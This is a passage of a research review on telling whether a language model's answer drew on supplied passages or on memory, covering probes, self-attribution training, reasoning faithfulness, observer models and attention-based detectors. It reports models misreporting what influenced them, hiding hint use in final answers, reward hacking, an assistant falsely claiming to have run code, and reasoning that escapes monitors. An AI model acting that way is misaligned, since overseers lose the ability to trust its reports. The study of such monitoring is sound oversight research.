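The method runs the model twice, with a document in the prompt and without it. At each of several layers, it takes the difference between the two internal states at the last token and reduces this difference to one number. A simple classifier then learns to predict from these numbers whether the document was in the model's training data. On Wikipedia passages, its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. The best methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored 0.55 to 0.60.

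Yu and colleagues say clearly that this doesn't establish which source an answer used. A model can read a document it also saw in training, and it can recall a fact from training even when it is given a new document. Their signal concerns prior exposure, which makes an answer from memory possible.

Even the claim about exposure is uncertain, because the classifier could have been detecting the age of the passages. The "seen" passages dated from before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018, but all the models came out years later and may well have trained on both. The signal persisted when the researchers matched passages by topic, and the classifier also worked on a set of books. On another Wikipedia dataset, however, its performance fell to chance, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55. The researchers attribute this to the seen and unseen documents coming from different sources,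 but that difference would normally make the two groups easier to tell apart.

It seems better to train a detector on cases where the model had only one source. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built such cases from Wikipedia. If a model could supply a name unaided, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to remember it. They left in the names it couldn't supply, which it had to read. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two cases using the model's internal states.

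The classifiers reached F1 scores of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.65 for classifiers that saw only the text. The wording of the passages therefore explains some of their performance, but far from all of it. When the model knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant, the classifiers attributed 92% of answers to memory, which suggests that they weren't just detecting whether a passage was present.

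When the passage and the model's memory could both supply the answer, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the 7B model followed the edited passage for 87% of known values, but the questions and measurements were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Nobody knows the true source of the answers the classifiers labelled, which may have come from both the passage and memory. A good next experiment would be to run these classifiers on claims that value substitution has already labelled, because Abbas and colleagues didn't test any method that reads internal states.

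A classifier may detect a signal that the model doesn't use. Shih and colleagues found an internal direction that showed almost perfectly whether a prompt presented a claim as reliable (AUROC of at least 0.995). A direction found using facts about states also worked on facts about countries, and vice versa. But changing the model's state along that direction at any one layer shifted its choice between context and memory by at most 4 percentage points, while rewording the prompt shifted it by 45 to 49. In their colour experiment, changing eight layers together had a much larger effect, so a test on one layer can miss a signal spread across several.

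Another way to rule out memory is to use documents about things that don't exist. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs factual documents with fictitious versions and tests models on both. When models answered correctly for only one document in a pair, it was more often the factual one. Memory probably helped with the factual documents, although *MemoReason* notes that this pattern doesn't establish that models copied remembered answers. Developers can use such pairs to test a model before release, but not to determine where a particular answer came from once the model is in use.

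### Deciding whether to flag a claim

A detector can be imperfect and still be worth using if missed claims cost much more than false alarms. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed claim cost c. If a share p of the flags are correct (the detector's *precision*), the average gain from a flag is

p × c − (1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than 1 / (1 + c). More than half of the flags must be correct if the two errors are equally bad, and more than a quarter if a miss is three times as bad as the other error.

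Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and, at the 7B model's rate, 82 of them come from memory. A detector catches 60% of those 82 and wrongly flags 15% of the other 918. It raises about 187 flags, of which 49 are correct and 138 are false, so its precision is 26%.

| Cost of a miss | Precision needed | Saved by 49 correct flags | Cost of 138 false flags | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49 | 138 | −89 |
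| 3 | 25% | 147 | 138 | 9 |
| 5 | 17% | 245 | 138 | 107 |

The detector is worth using once a miss does about 2.8 times as much harm as a false alarm. With the smallest Qwen model, only 12 claims in 1,000 would come from memory, so the same detector would have a precision below 5%. It would be worth using only if a miss did at least about 21 times as much harm as a false alarm.

None of the detectors that Abbas and colleagues tested exceeded 45% precision, so flagging claims never reduced total error when misses and false alarms were weighted equally. When a miss was weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm, the best result was a 46% reduction in total weighted error, for the 14B model. That required flagging 35% of the claims, and someone would have to check the citations for all of them.

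The right value of c depends on the job. If a model remembers the year a bridge opened and the cited passage confirms it, a miss does the reader little harm. A miss could do a lot of harm on an airline's website, where a model answering from memory may quote a refund policy the airline has since changed.

An overseer could also use the detector to decide which claims to test by value substitution. In the example, this would take at most 187 extra answers instead of 1,000, and it would separate the 49 correct flags from the 138 false ones wherever the claim contained a fact that could be changed. The 33 remembered claims that the detector missed would still go undetected.

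## Asking the model what it relied on

Asking the model what it relied on would be much easier than value substitution, which requires a second answer and a fact that software can change. A citation is already a limited self-report, though a few planted words can change which passage the model cites. A model can also state directly what its answer depended on, and developers can train it to do this more accurately.

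*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) defines *self-attribution* as naming the supplied information that an answer depends on, or stating that it depends on none. A model can get this wrong by leaving out information that changed its answer, or by crediting information that made no difference.

### Scoring the model's account

To find out whether a self-attribution is true, Zhou and colleagues use a removal test. Suppose a user asks when the Veldan Bridge opened and adds, "I think it was 1931, but I'm not sure." The model answers 1931. The researcher then asks the same question four more times without the suggestion and counts how many of the new answers are 1931:

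| Answer with the suggestion | Reruns that give 1931 | The suggestion was |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0 or 1 | Influential |
| 1931 | 2 | Unscored |
| 1931 | 3 or 4 | Non-influential |
| Another year | Any number | Non-influential |

Zhou and colleagues estimate that a fresh set of four reruns would leave 97–98% of the labels unchanged.

They then compare the labels with what the model reported, using

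balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential cases credited + share of non-influential cases not credited)

Suppose the suggestion influenced 20 answers out of 100. The model credits it in 12 of those 20 and in 8 of the other 80. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.60 + 0.90) = 0.75. A model that never credited the suggestion would be right 80 times out of 100, but its balanced accuracy would be ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.50, the same as guessing.

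A "non-influential" suggestion may still have made the model more confident in a year it could already recall, and the test can't detect that change.

### What frontier models disclose

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues gave eleven frontier models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. They asked each question once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one. They told each model to end with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge.

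The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited influential suggestions in only 1–31% of cases. The other two credited more, but they also credited many suggestions that hadn't mattered. These are six of the eleven:

| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
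| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

The models nearly always wrote the line, so formatting wasn't the problem. They rarely disclosed the influence anywhere else in the answer either.

Undisclosed influence was still fairly uncommon, because suggestions seldom changed these models' answers. Suggestions influenced 126 of about 3,400 responses from Claude Opus 5.5, and roughly 13 of those disclosed it, so about 3% of all its responses had an undisclosed influence. The problem is bigger in weaker models such as Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Wrong suggestions swayed its answers 24% of the time, and it disclosed only 6% of the suggestions that influenced it.

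The wording of the instruction may partly explain the low scores, since a model could reasonably read "depends on" in more than one way. Zhou and colleagues also tried a stricter version that told the model to name only information without which its answer would have been different. Qwen3-8B's score rose by 0.04 to 0.07, but it still credited only about one influential suggestion in five. Two other open models didn't improve. The frontier models weren't tested with the stricter version, which might raise their scores somewhat.

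A model's score can also depend heavily on where the information appears. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained an answer key, the model credited the key in 92% of the cases where it influenced the answer and in none of the cases where it didn't. The model credited users' suggestions in only 8% of the cases where they influenced the answer. An overseer therefore can't test a model on one kind of information and assume that its reports about retrieved passages will be equally good.

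### Training the final statement

Zhou and colleagues then trained models to report their dependence, using a method called CREDIT:

1. The model answers a question that comes with some extra information, and ends with its statement of what it relied on.
2. Four reruns without the information show whether it was influential.
3. Software replaces the statement with a true one and leaves the reasoning and answer alone. If the information was influential, the new statement names it and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise the statement is "none".
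4. The researchers train the model on these corrected responses.

The labels come from the model's own behaviour, so nobody has to write them by hand. These are the balanced accuracies for user suggestions before and after training. The small test had 105 trivia questions, and the large one used the same questions as the frontier models:

| Model | Small test, before | After | Large test, before | After |
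|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

The fair way to compare the trained models with the frontier models is on the large test, where the trained models scored about 0.80 and the best frontier model scored 0.66. All four trained models are small, and nobody knows whether a frontier model would gain as much from the same training.

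Training the reasoning instead of the final statement worked much less well. Whenever a suggestion had been influential, the researchers inserted a sentence into Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledging that it was shaping the answer. After training on these examples, the model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50 in its final answer. The scores were almost the same, 0.73 and 0.50, when the training left out the model's original final statements, many of which wrongly read "none" and might have taught it to deny the influence. A model can apparently learn to acknowledge an influence in one place without acknowledging it in the other.

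#### What carried over to other information

CREDIT's training examples covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The skill carried over to some kinds of information not included in the training. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 when the answer was in a metadata tag attached to the question, and from 0.68 to 0.79 when the user claimed to be a professor in the field. These gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08 when the researchers reworded the information, so the model may have partly learned to recognise particular phrasings.

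The effect of training didn't carry over to notes in the system prompt, where the score went from 0.62 to 0.63. When a plainly worded note gave a wrong answer, the trained model answered correctly 1% of the time, so it almost always followed the note. It credited such notes in 2% of the cases where they influenced its answer.

The result for retrieved passages is more encouraging. Zhou and colleagues used passages from an existing benchmark, each supporting a wrong answer to a science question. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited the passage in 98% of cases where it influenced the answer and 65% of cases where it did not, so crediting the passage was weak evidence of influence. After training, these rates fell to 86–92% and 21–38% across three runs, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77–0.84.

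Models had more difficulty identifying what they had relied on when two pieces of information disagreed. The three main models scored between 0.75 and 0.79, up from 0.61–0.67, and most of the remaining errors were omissions. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models reported it only 8–9% of the time. This matters for retrieval because a search usually returns several passages, which don't always agree.

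Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting when it relied on anything else. Its balanced accuracy on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user's suggestion or nothing.

#### Agreement or dependence

A model could do well on much of this test by crediting the suggestion whenever its answer matched the suggestion. This rule requires no self-knowledge and scores 0.76–0.89 overall. On the large test, it scores higher than CREDIT for the smaller DeepSeek model (0.87 versus 0.80).

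The rule works because half the suggestions were wrong. A model that gives a strange wrong answer just after a user proposed it almost certainly got it from the user. When the suggestion is correct, the model may have known the answer anyway, and the rule scores only 0.53–0.58 for the Qwen models, while CREDIT scores 0.72–0.83. Among answers that agree with the suggestion, the rule is no better than guessing, but CREDIT scores 0.69–0.82 on the three main models, so they did learn something about dependence from it.

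Trained models still report relying on information that merely agrees with their answer. Of the 142 times that the trained Qwen3-8B credited information it hadn't needed, its answer agreed with the information 139 times. For example, a user correctly suggested that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses. The model answered 32 in all four reruns without the suggestion, but wrote that it would not have given this answer without it. This kind of error is likely to be common with retrieved passages, which often state facts that the model already knows.

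Some of the reports may also reflect how hard the question looks. When an answer matched the suggestion, a simple classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer predicted whether the suggestion had influenced the model, with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the model's own statement raised this to 0.87. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim that their models report dependence accurately, not that the models observe their own workings.

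### Reading the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text might be a better record of what they used. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), an early study of this question, found that reasoning models often don't mention the hints that influence them.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open models on multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, and collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the answer the hint pointed to. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained words related to the hint but the answer didn't. In another 11.8%, neither did. Reading only the answers would therefore have revealed a mention of the hint in about a third of the cases, and reading the reasoning too would have raised that to 88%. In a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B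 acknowledged the hint 93% of the time in its reasoning and never in its answers.

Reading the reasoning clearly helps, but the 88% figure comes from counting keywords. A model can mention a hint to dismiss it, or mention it and then give another reason for its choice. In one case from the CREDIT experiments, the reasoning was more accurate than the final statement. When a metadata tag claimed that Ramón Mercader had assassinated Fidel Castro, the trained model gave that answer, although it had named Leon Trotsky in all four reruns. The model credited the tag in its reasoning, but its final statement was "none". Among responses whose reasoning included a draft of the statement, the final version contradicted the draft 26% of the time, compared with 2% before training.

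#### Search agents

For an agent that searches several times, the reasoning is also supposed to connect one search with the next. *Beyond Correctness* tests the links separately: whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning uses what the search returned, and whether the last piece of reasoning supports the answer. These are the shares of cases that passed for Search-R1, on simple questions (Natural Questions) and on questions that need several facts (HotpotQA):

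| Link | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning to query | 93.5% | 81.7% |
| Search results to reasoning | 68.5% | 56.4% |
| Reasoning to answer | 80.8% | 77.4% |

The link between retrieval and use is the weakest. A version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting scored far lower on this link, at 24.1% on Natural Questions, but answered slightly more questions correctly (48.8% against 48.0%). It often went straight to the next query without discussing the documents. It probably still used the documents in ways its written reasoning didn't show, since answering without search scored only 13.4%.

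The researchers then rewarded an agent for reasoning that used its search results. On average across seven sets of questions, the score for this use of search results rose from 0.61 to 0.70, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The first gain is less impressive because the same model gave the rewards and the scores. But the score for the link from reasoning to answer also rose, from 0.81 to 0.87, although this agent wasn't rewarded for it.

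The timing of the reward also mattered. When it applied from the start of training, the reasoning score reached 0.77 but accuracy was only 43.3%. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent learned to satisfy the measure instead of doing the task well. They got better answers by training for correctness first.

All three checks compare one piece of text with another, so an agent that summarises a passage accurately but then answers from memory can pass them all. An overseer still needs a removal or substitution test to rule this out.

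#### Reasoning that never gets written

A model's written reasoning may leave out steps it took, and models are getting better at solving problems without writing the steps down. The UK AI Security Institute has measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes.

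In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's paper on this work, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links unwritten reasoning to better pretraining, so the ability to reason this way will probably keep improving as models do. Mathematics problems don't test retrieval, but a model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics unaided could presumably also retrieve a fact and draw a conclusion from it without writing either step.

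### A separate observer

An assistant may give a poor account of itself because its training rewards helpful answers about the world rather than accurate ones about its own behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026; code hosted by the AI research lab Transluce) tries to fix this by giving the model a second role, the *observer*. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant, sees the whole conversation, and only answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. The assistant never sees these questions or answers.

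The researchers trained an observer on Qwen3.6-27B by checking its answers against the assistant's behaviour. In one task, the observer predicted what the assistant would do with a prompt. In another, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the resulting style without seeing the instruction. Later in training, the observer had to say how the assistant's behaviour would change if someone edited the prompt, which is close to what a removal test measures.

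They then tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour that were not in its training, including changing an ethical judgement to match the user's view, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. In one example, the assistant claimed to have run code when it hadn't, and repeated the claim when the user asked. The observer correctly reported that no code had run.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
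| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A model trained to interpret the assistant's internal states | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

The observer may do well because it shares the assistant's weights. Two larger models with the same training but different weights scored 0.684 and 0.647. However, both did worse than the outside model in the table, which had no such training. The training may have suited the larger models badly, in which case the gap between them and the observer overstates the benefit of sharing weights.

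Unexpectedly, the training also made the assistant easier to monitor by other methods. The score for asking it directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892, almost as good as the observer's 0.899 on the same retrained assistant. The researchers don't know why. The skill of self-report may have spread to the assistant, or its behaviour may have changed in ways that made it easier to judge.

The observer lost its advantage when the methods could reason before answering, scoring 0.823 against 0.822 for GLM-5.3, a much larger model that read the transcript. The study used only one assistant, with its reasoning turned off, and only 40 test cases involved cheating on code. It scored the observer's yes-or-no judgements, not its explanations. It also didn't test whether the observer could identify which retrieved passage an answer depended on, so the method's value for separating retrieval from use is unproven,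 though its training on edited prompts makes it promising.

### When to ask and when to rerun

If an overseer can rerun the model, that is the better test. A single rerun without the suggestion matched Zhou and colleagues' labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, compared with 0.79–0.90 for their trained models' statements. (The 0.97 is a little generous, because that rerun was one of the four that set the label.)

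The more information the model is given, the more reruns are needed. Testing ten passages with four reruns each would take 40 extra answers, and finding passages that matter only in combination would take more. A trained model includes its statement in the original answer, so a user who has only that answer can read it. The developer has to be able to train the model and run the counterfactual tests beforehand.

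Zhou and colleagues also point out that some information is hard to remove without changing the task, such as a system prompt or a tool result in the middle of an agent's work. Self-report would be most useful in these cases, but CREDIT's worst results were on system prompts. It did much better on tool outputs, but only when its training had included them.

The same removal test supplies both CREDIT's training labels and its scores, so its gains need confirming with a different test. An overseer could change a fact in a passage and compare the new answer with the model's statement of what it relied on. The observer's developers advise against using its reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to behave in ways the observer misses.

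An overseer who uses trained statements should keep rerunning a random sample of answers, including those marked "none". Even after training, Qwen3-8B failed to credit 32% of influential suggestions on the large test, and a user who reads "none" has no reason to look further.

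## Watching retrieval inside the model

A model's statement of what it used may be wrong, and rerunning the model without each passage takes a lot of compute. An overseer with access to the model's internals could instead examine its attention, which carries information from the passages to the answer. The attention weights look like a record of what the model read. At each token, every attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it can draw on. For example, a head might give 0.7 to the "1931" in passage A and spread the other 0.3 over the rest of the prompt.

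### What attention weights show

In 2019, researchers argued about whether weights like these explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. One classifier labelled a movie review negative and gave a lot of weight to the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights, favouring words such as "was", that produced the same label.

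They also compared the weights with leave-one-out scores using Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged about 0.3 on movie reviews and 0.16 on questions about news articles.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights agree only weakly with leave-one-out scores, but did not accept their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each review while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

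Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether attention weights carry information by giving them to a simpler network that processed each word separately. When detecting diabetes in hospital records, this network reached an F1 of 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with weights from a model trained to produce different ones, and 0.40 with equal weights. On a second medical task, though, the weights from the model trained to differ worked just as well as the original ones.

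So the weights aren't arbitrary, but both sides agreed that they were a poor guide to leave-one-out results, which measure how the output changes when part of the input is removed. An overseer who wants to know which passage influenced an answer needs that measurement. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate was mostly about an older kind of network with one attention mechanism. Transformers have hundreds of attention heads or more, so these results don't settle the question for current models.

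There are good reasons for caution with transformers too. A head's weights show where it takes information from, but not what it takes. Leaving aside some rescaling, a head's direct effect on the choice between 1931 and 1947 is

effect = Σ αᵢ × cᵢ

where αᵢ is the head's weight on position i, and cᵢ measures how strongly the information it copies from there favours 1931. Suppose the head gives passage A a weight of 0.7 but copies information that barely favours 1931 (c = 0.1). It gives passage B a weight of only 0.1, but what it copies from there strongly favours 1931 (c = 3). Passage A then contributes 0.07 and passage B contributes 0.30. The head might be taking from passage A only the fact that the answer is a year, while the model gets the year itself from passage B or from its weights.

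The vector at a position also contains information from earlier text, so a head that attends to passage B may pick up information from passage A. Jain and Wallace's results suggest that this mixing matters. When they used a network that encoded each word separately, the agreement between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance rose from about 0.37 to 0.65 on movie reviews. Attention weights must also add up to 1, so a head gives weight to some positions even when none are relevant.

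Attention weights are more useful when researchers calibrate them against the effects of removing sources. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that learns how much to rely on each attention head, so that the combined weights predict what removing a source would do. It performs about as well as methods that need much more computation, but researchers still need removals to determine which heads are worth watching.

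### Heads that copy from the context

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that find and copy text. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated document and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. They scored each head like this:

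1. As the model writes each token of its answer, find the position to which the head gives the most weight.
2. Count a copy if that position is inside the needle and holds the same token that the model is writing.
3. Divide the number of needle tokens the head copied by the number of tokens in the needle.

A head that copies 3 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.3. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, with documents of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called a head a *retrieval head* if its average was above 0.1. Only 3–6% of heads qualified. Fine-tuned models mostly had the same retrieval heads as the models they came from.

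The score records only that a head attended to a word as the model wrote it, so the researchers also disabled heads to see whether retrieval depended on them. With the 50 highest-scoring heads disabled (about 5% of all heads), every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less. Without its retrieval heads, one model still wrote fluently but recommended going to the beach. With only some of them disabled, a model could mention the sandwich from the needle but leave out the park.

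The effect was smaller on more realistic questions about recent news articles, where disabling retrieval heads lowered the F1 of Mistral-7B, a small open model, by up to 23%. Other heads probably help with ordinary reading.

Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on general knowledge and mathematics. Disabling the retrieval heads had little effect when the model answered immediately, but did a lot of harm when it wrote out its reasoning first, because it could no longer look back properly at the question and its earlier steps. This makes it hard to divide a model into one part that retrieves and another that reasons, since each new step of written reasoning has to retrieve the previous ones.

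An active retrieval head doesn't guarantee a correct retrieval. In some errors, the heads were active but copied from the wrong part of the document. In others, they mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which gave the model almost no information.

### Which heads to watch

Wu and colleagues' rule misses any head that finds the right passage without copying its words. If the county history had read "traffic first crossed in the spring of 1931", a head might link that phrase to a question about the bridge's opening without copying any of it.

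Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore scored heads by how much attention they direct from the question to the relevant passage:

score = (1 / number of question tokens) × Σ attention from each question token to each token of the relevant passage

Researchers chose the new set of heads using 70 realistic questions about long chat histories. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads under the new rule were also in the top 32 under the older rule. Disabling the new set made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Disabling the old set did much less harm, even though researchers had used that test to choose it.

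These heads are also good at finding relevant passages. When Zhang and colleagues ranked passages by how much attention the best heads gave them, the top ten contained 91.8% of the relevant material, compared with 79.2% for the best separate search model they tested. Qiu, Embar and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting In-context Retrieval and Reasoning for Long-context Large Language Models*, used a similar ranking to shorten the context before the model answered. Such a ranking gives an overseer a short list of passages to check.

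But the ranking measures a passage's relevance to the question, not its influence on the answer. Zhang and colleagues' score uses attention from the question, which the model computes before it generates any of the answer. A model that gets 1931 from passage A and one that gets it from its weights could therefore give the passage the same score.

A fixed list of heads also turns out to be a rough approximation. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying rule separately to each token that a model wrote:

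| Model | Average heads copying at each token | Heads that copied at least once | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 238 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 415 | 1,152 |

An overseer who watched only the 20 heads that copy most often would miss many of the heads copying a particular token. Lin and colleagues ran the model once to see which heads were copying, then disabled those heads and ran the same step again. This did far more damage than disabling the same number of heads from a fixed list. The comparison slightly favors the first method, because the first run identifies the heads copying that very token, but it shows that the usual heads can't simply replace the disabled ones.

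They also found that a model's internal state predicts, up to several tokens ahead, which heads will be copying, and they suggest that the model plans its retrieval. A simpler explanation is that a model in the middle of copying a sentence will usually keep copying it.

Retrieval heads can find the right text even when the model gets the answer wrong. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on following a path through a long list of links. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the share of correct steps fell from over 90% to about 20%. The retrieval heads still ranked the correct link in the top 5% at most steps, but the total attention they gave it fell sharply.

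An overseer who saw only the ranking would conclude that retrieval had worked and blame the use step. Ye and colleagues think the signal from the right text was too diluted. They made every head attend more to the tokens that the retrieval heads had ranked highly, which improved results on some long-document tests by up to 25%. This supports their explanation, so an overseer should record both the right passage's rank and how much attention it gets.

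### A detector built on attention

Chuang and colleagues built a detector for claims that the context doesn't support. As described by Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, it compares each head's attention to the prompt with its attention to the text the model has already written:

lookback ratio = average weight per prompt token / (average weight per prompt token + average weight per new token)

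Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each token gets 1,024 ratios. The detector averages them over a stretch of text, and a simple classifier learns which combinations indicate an unsupported claim. The classifier was trained on news summaries and answers to questions in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported parts.

The ratio depends on the length of the text as well as on how the head divides its attention. If a head gives 80% of its attention to a 100-token prompt and 20% to 20 new tokens, its ratio is 0.44. With the same split and a 1,000-token prompt, the ratio is 0.07. A classifier trained on prompts of one length may therefore do badly on prompts of another length.

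The researchers trained the detector on one task and tested it on the other, and did the same with a classifier that used the model's internal states at layer 28. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | Text divided in advance | Every run of 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Answers | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.661 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | Answers | 0.820 | 0.660 |
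| Internal states | Answers | Summaries | 0.836 | 0.577 |
| Internal states | Summaries | Answers | 0.847 | 0.588 |

The higher scores come from text that the researchers had already divided into supported and unsupported parts. An overseer scanning an answer doesn't know where the unsupported parts begin and end, so the last column is more realistic.

Even a weak detector can help choose between drafts. Chuang and colleagues had the model write summaries eight tokens at a time, generating eight candidates for each chunk and keeping the one the detector scored best. This raised the share of correct summaries for another set of news articles from 49.0% to 58.6%.

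Lookback Lens did less well in later tests. In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) retrained it on the same Llama model with new data. When they trained it on answers and tested it on summaries, its AUROC was 0.64–0.68. In the other direction it was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. They suggest that counting attention to the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question, makes the ratio fragile. A version that counted only attention to the passage scored 0.66–0.72 across both directions.

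The detector is also hard to move to another model. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and heads. The ratios of heads in matching positions were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. LEMON therefore looks for patterns that don't depend on how a model's heads are numbered. On models outside its training data, its AUROC was up to 0.14 higher than that of the best alternative. However, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that access to a model's internals raised the best achievable performance but didn't bring consistent gains.

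Even a perfect detector of this kind would identify only unsupported claims, so it would miss cases where the model produces "1931" from memory and passage A happens to support it.

### Two stories and two questions

Variengien and Winsor ran the most direct test of whether a model separates the two steps, looking at whole layers instead of individual heads. They built ORION, a collection of 15 tasks that includes questions about stories, translation and code. Each prompt contains a context and a request for one piece of information from it. The researchers could pair any request in a task with any context from that task.

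Suppose a model receives two prompts. The first contains a story about Christopher, a veterinarian in Valencia, and a question about the city. The second contains a story about Bob in Paris and a question about the main character's name. The model normally answers "Valencia" to the first and "Bob" to the second.

The experiment, called *request-patching*, is a form of activation patching:

1. Run the first prompt and save the residual stream at the last token, at one chosen layer.
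2. Run the second prompt, but replace the residual stream at the same place with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and read the answer.

For Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, the result depends on the layer:

| Layer of the swap | Answer | What the model has done |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob | Answered the second question about the second story |
| 15 or 16 | Paris | Answered the first question about the second story |
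| After 27 | Valencia | Answered the first question about the first story |

The answer "Paris" is interesting because neither prompt would normally produce it. By layers 15 and 16, the last token's state contains the request for a city but not yet the city. The later layers then retrieve a city from the only story available to them, which is the one about Bob. The swap fails if it comes too early, because the model can still pick up the second question from its prompt, or too late, because the model has already retrieved "Valencia".

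Variengien and Winsor repeated this on 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, testing each model only on tasks it could already do. In 98 of the 106 model-task pairs, a swap at the best layer gave the mixed answer at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives to a correct answer. Most of the exceptions involved large models on a simple task of continuing a repeated pattern.

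The swap also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the saved state must represent the question's meaning and not just its wording or position.

Forming the request and fetching the answer are both parts of retrieval, so the experiment doesn't show that a model keeps retrieval separate from using what it retrieved, such as deciding which of two conflicting dates to trust.

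#### Layers but not components

The clean division does not hold for individual heads. When Variengien and Winsor examined Pythia-2.8b more closely, they found no fixed set of components that fetched the answer. Some heads helped fetch the city only when it had a particular name. One helped fetch Cusco but did little for other cities.

This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the heads that copy change from token to token, and van Dort and Heuss's finding that no single component controls citing. An overseer can tell roughly at which layers a model fetches an answer, but can't rely on the same few heads to fetch it every time.

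The swap seems to use the model's normal mechanisms. The late components' effects and attention patterns differed by less than 12% between a patched run and a run on an ordinary prompt with the same story and question.

### Overriding distracting text

If the model stores the request in one place, an overseer can replace it. Variengien and Winsor tried this on prompts that asked for the city in a story but also contained text meant to make the model name a different city. They wrote one clean prompt, checked by hand that the model answered it correctly, and saved the model's state at the layer where request-patching worked best. They then copied this state into the model's run on every other prompt, without needing to know the right answers to those prompts.

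They used two kinds of distracting text. One was an English instruction that mentioned a "next story" set in another city, which fooled the small model. The other repeated a Russian sentence seven times, giving another city as the setting, and fooled the large one. These are the percentages of correct answers:

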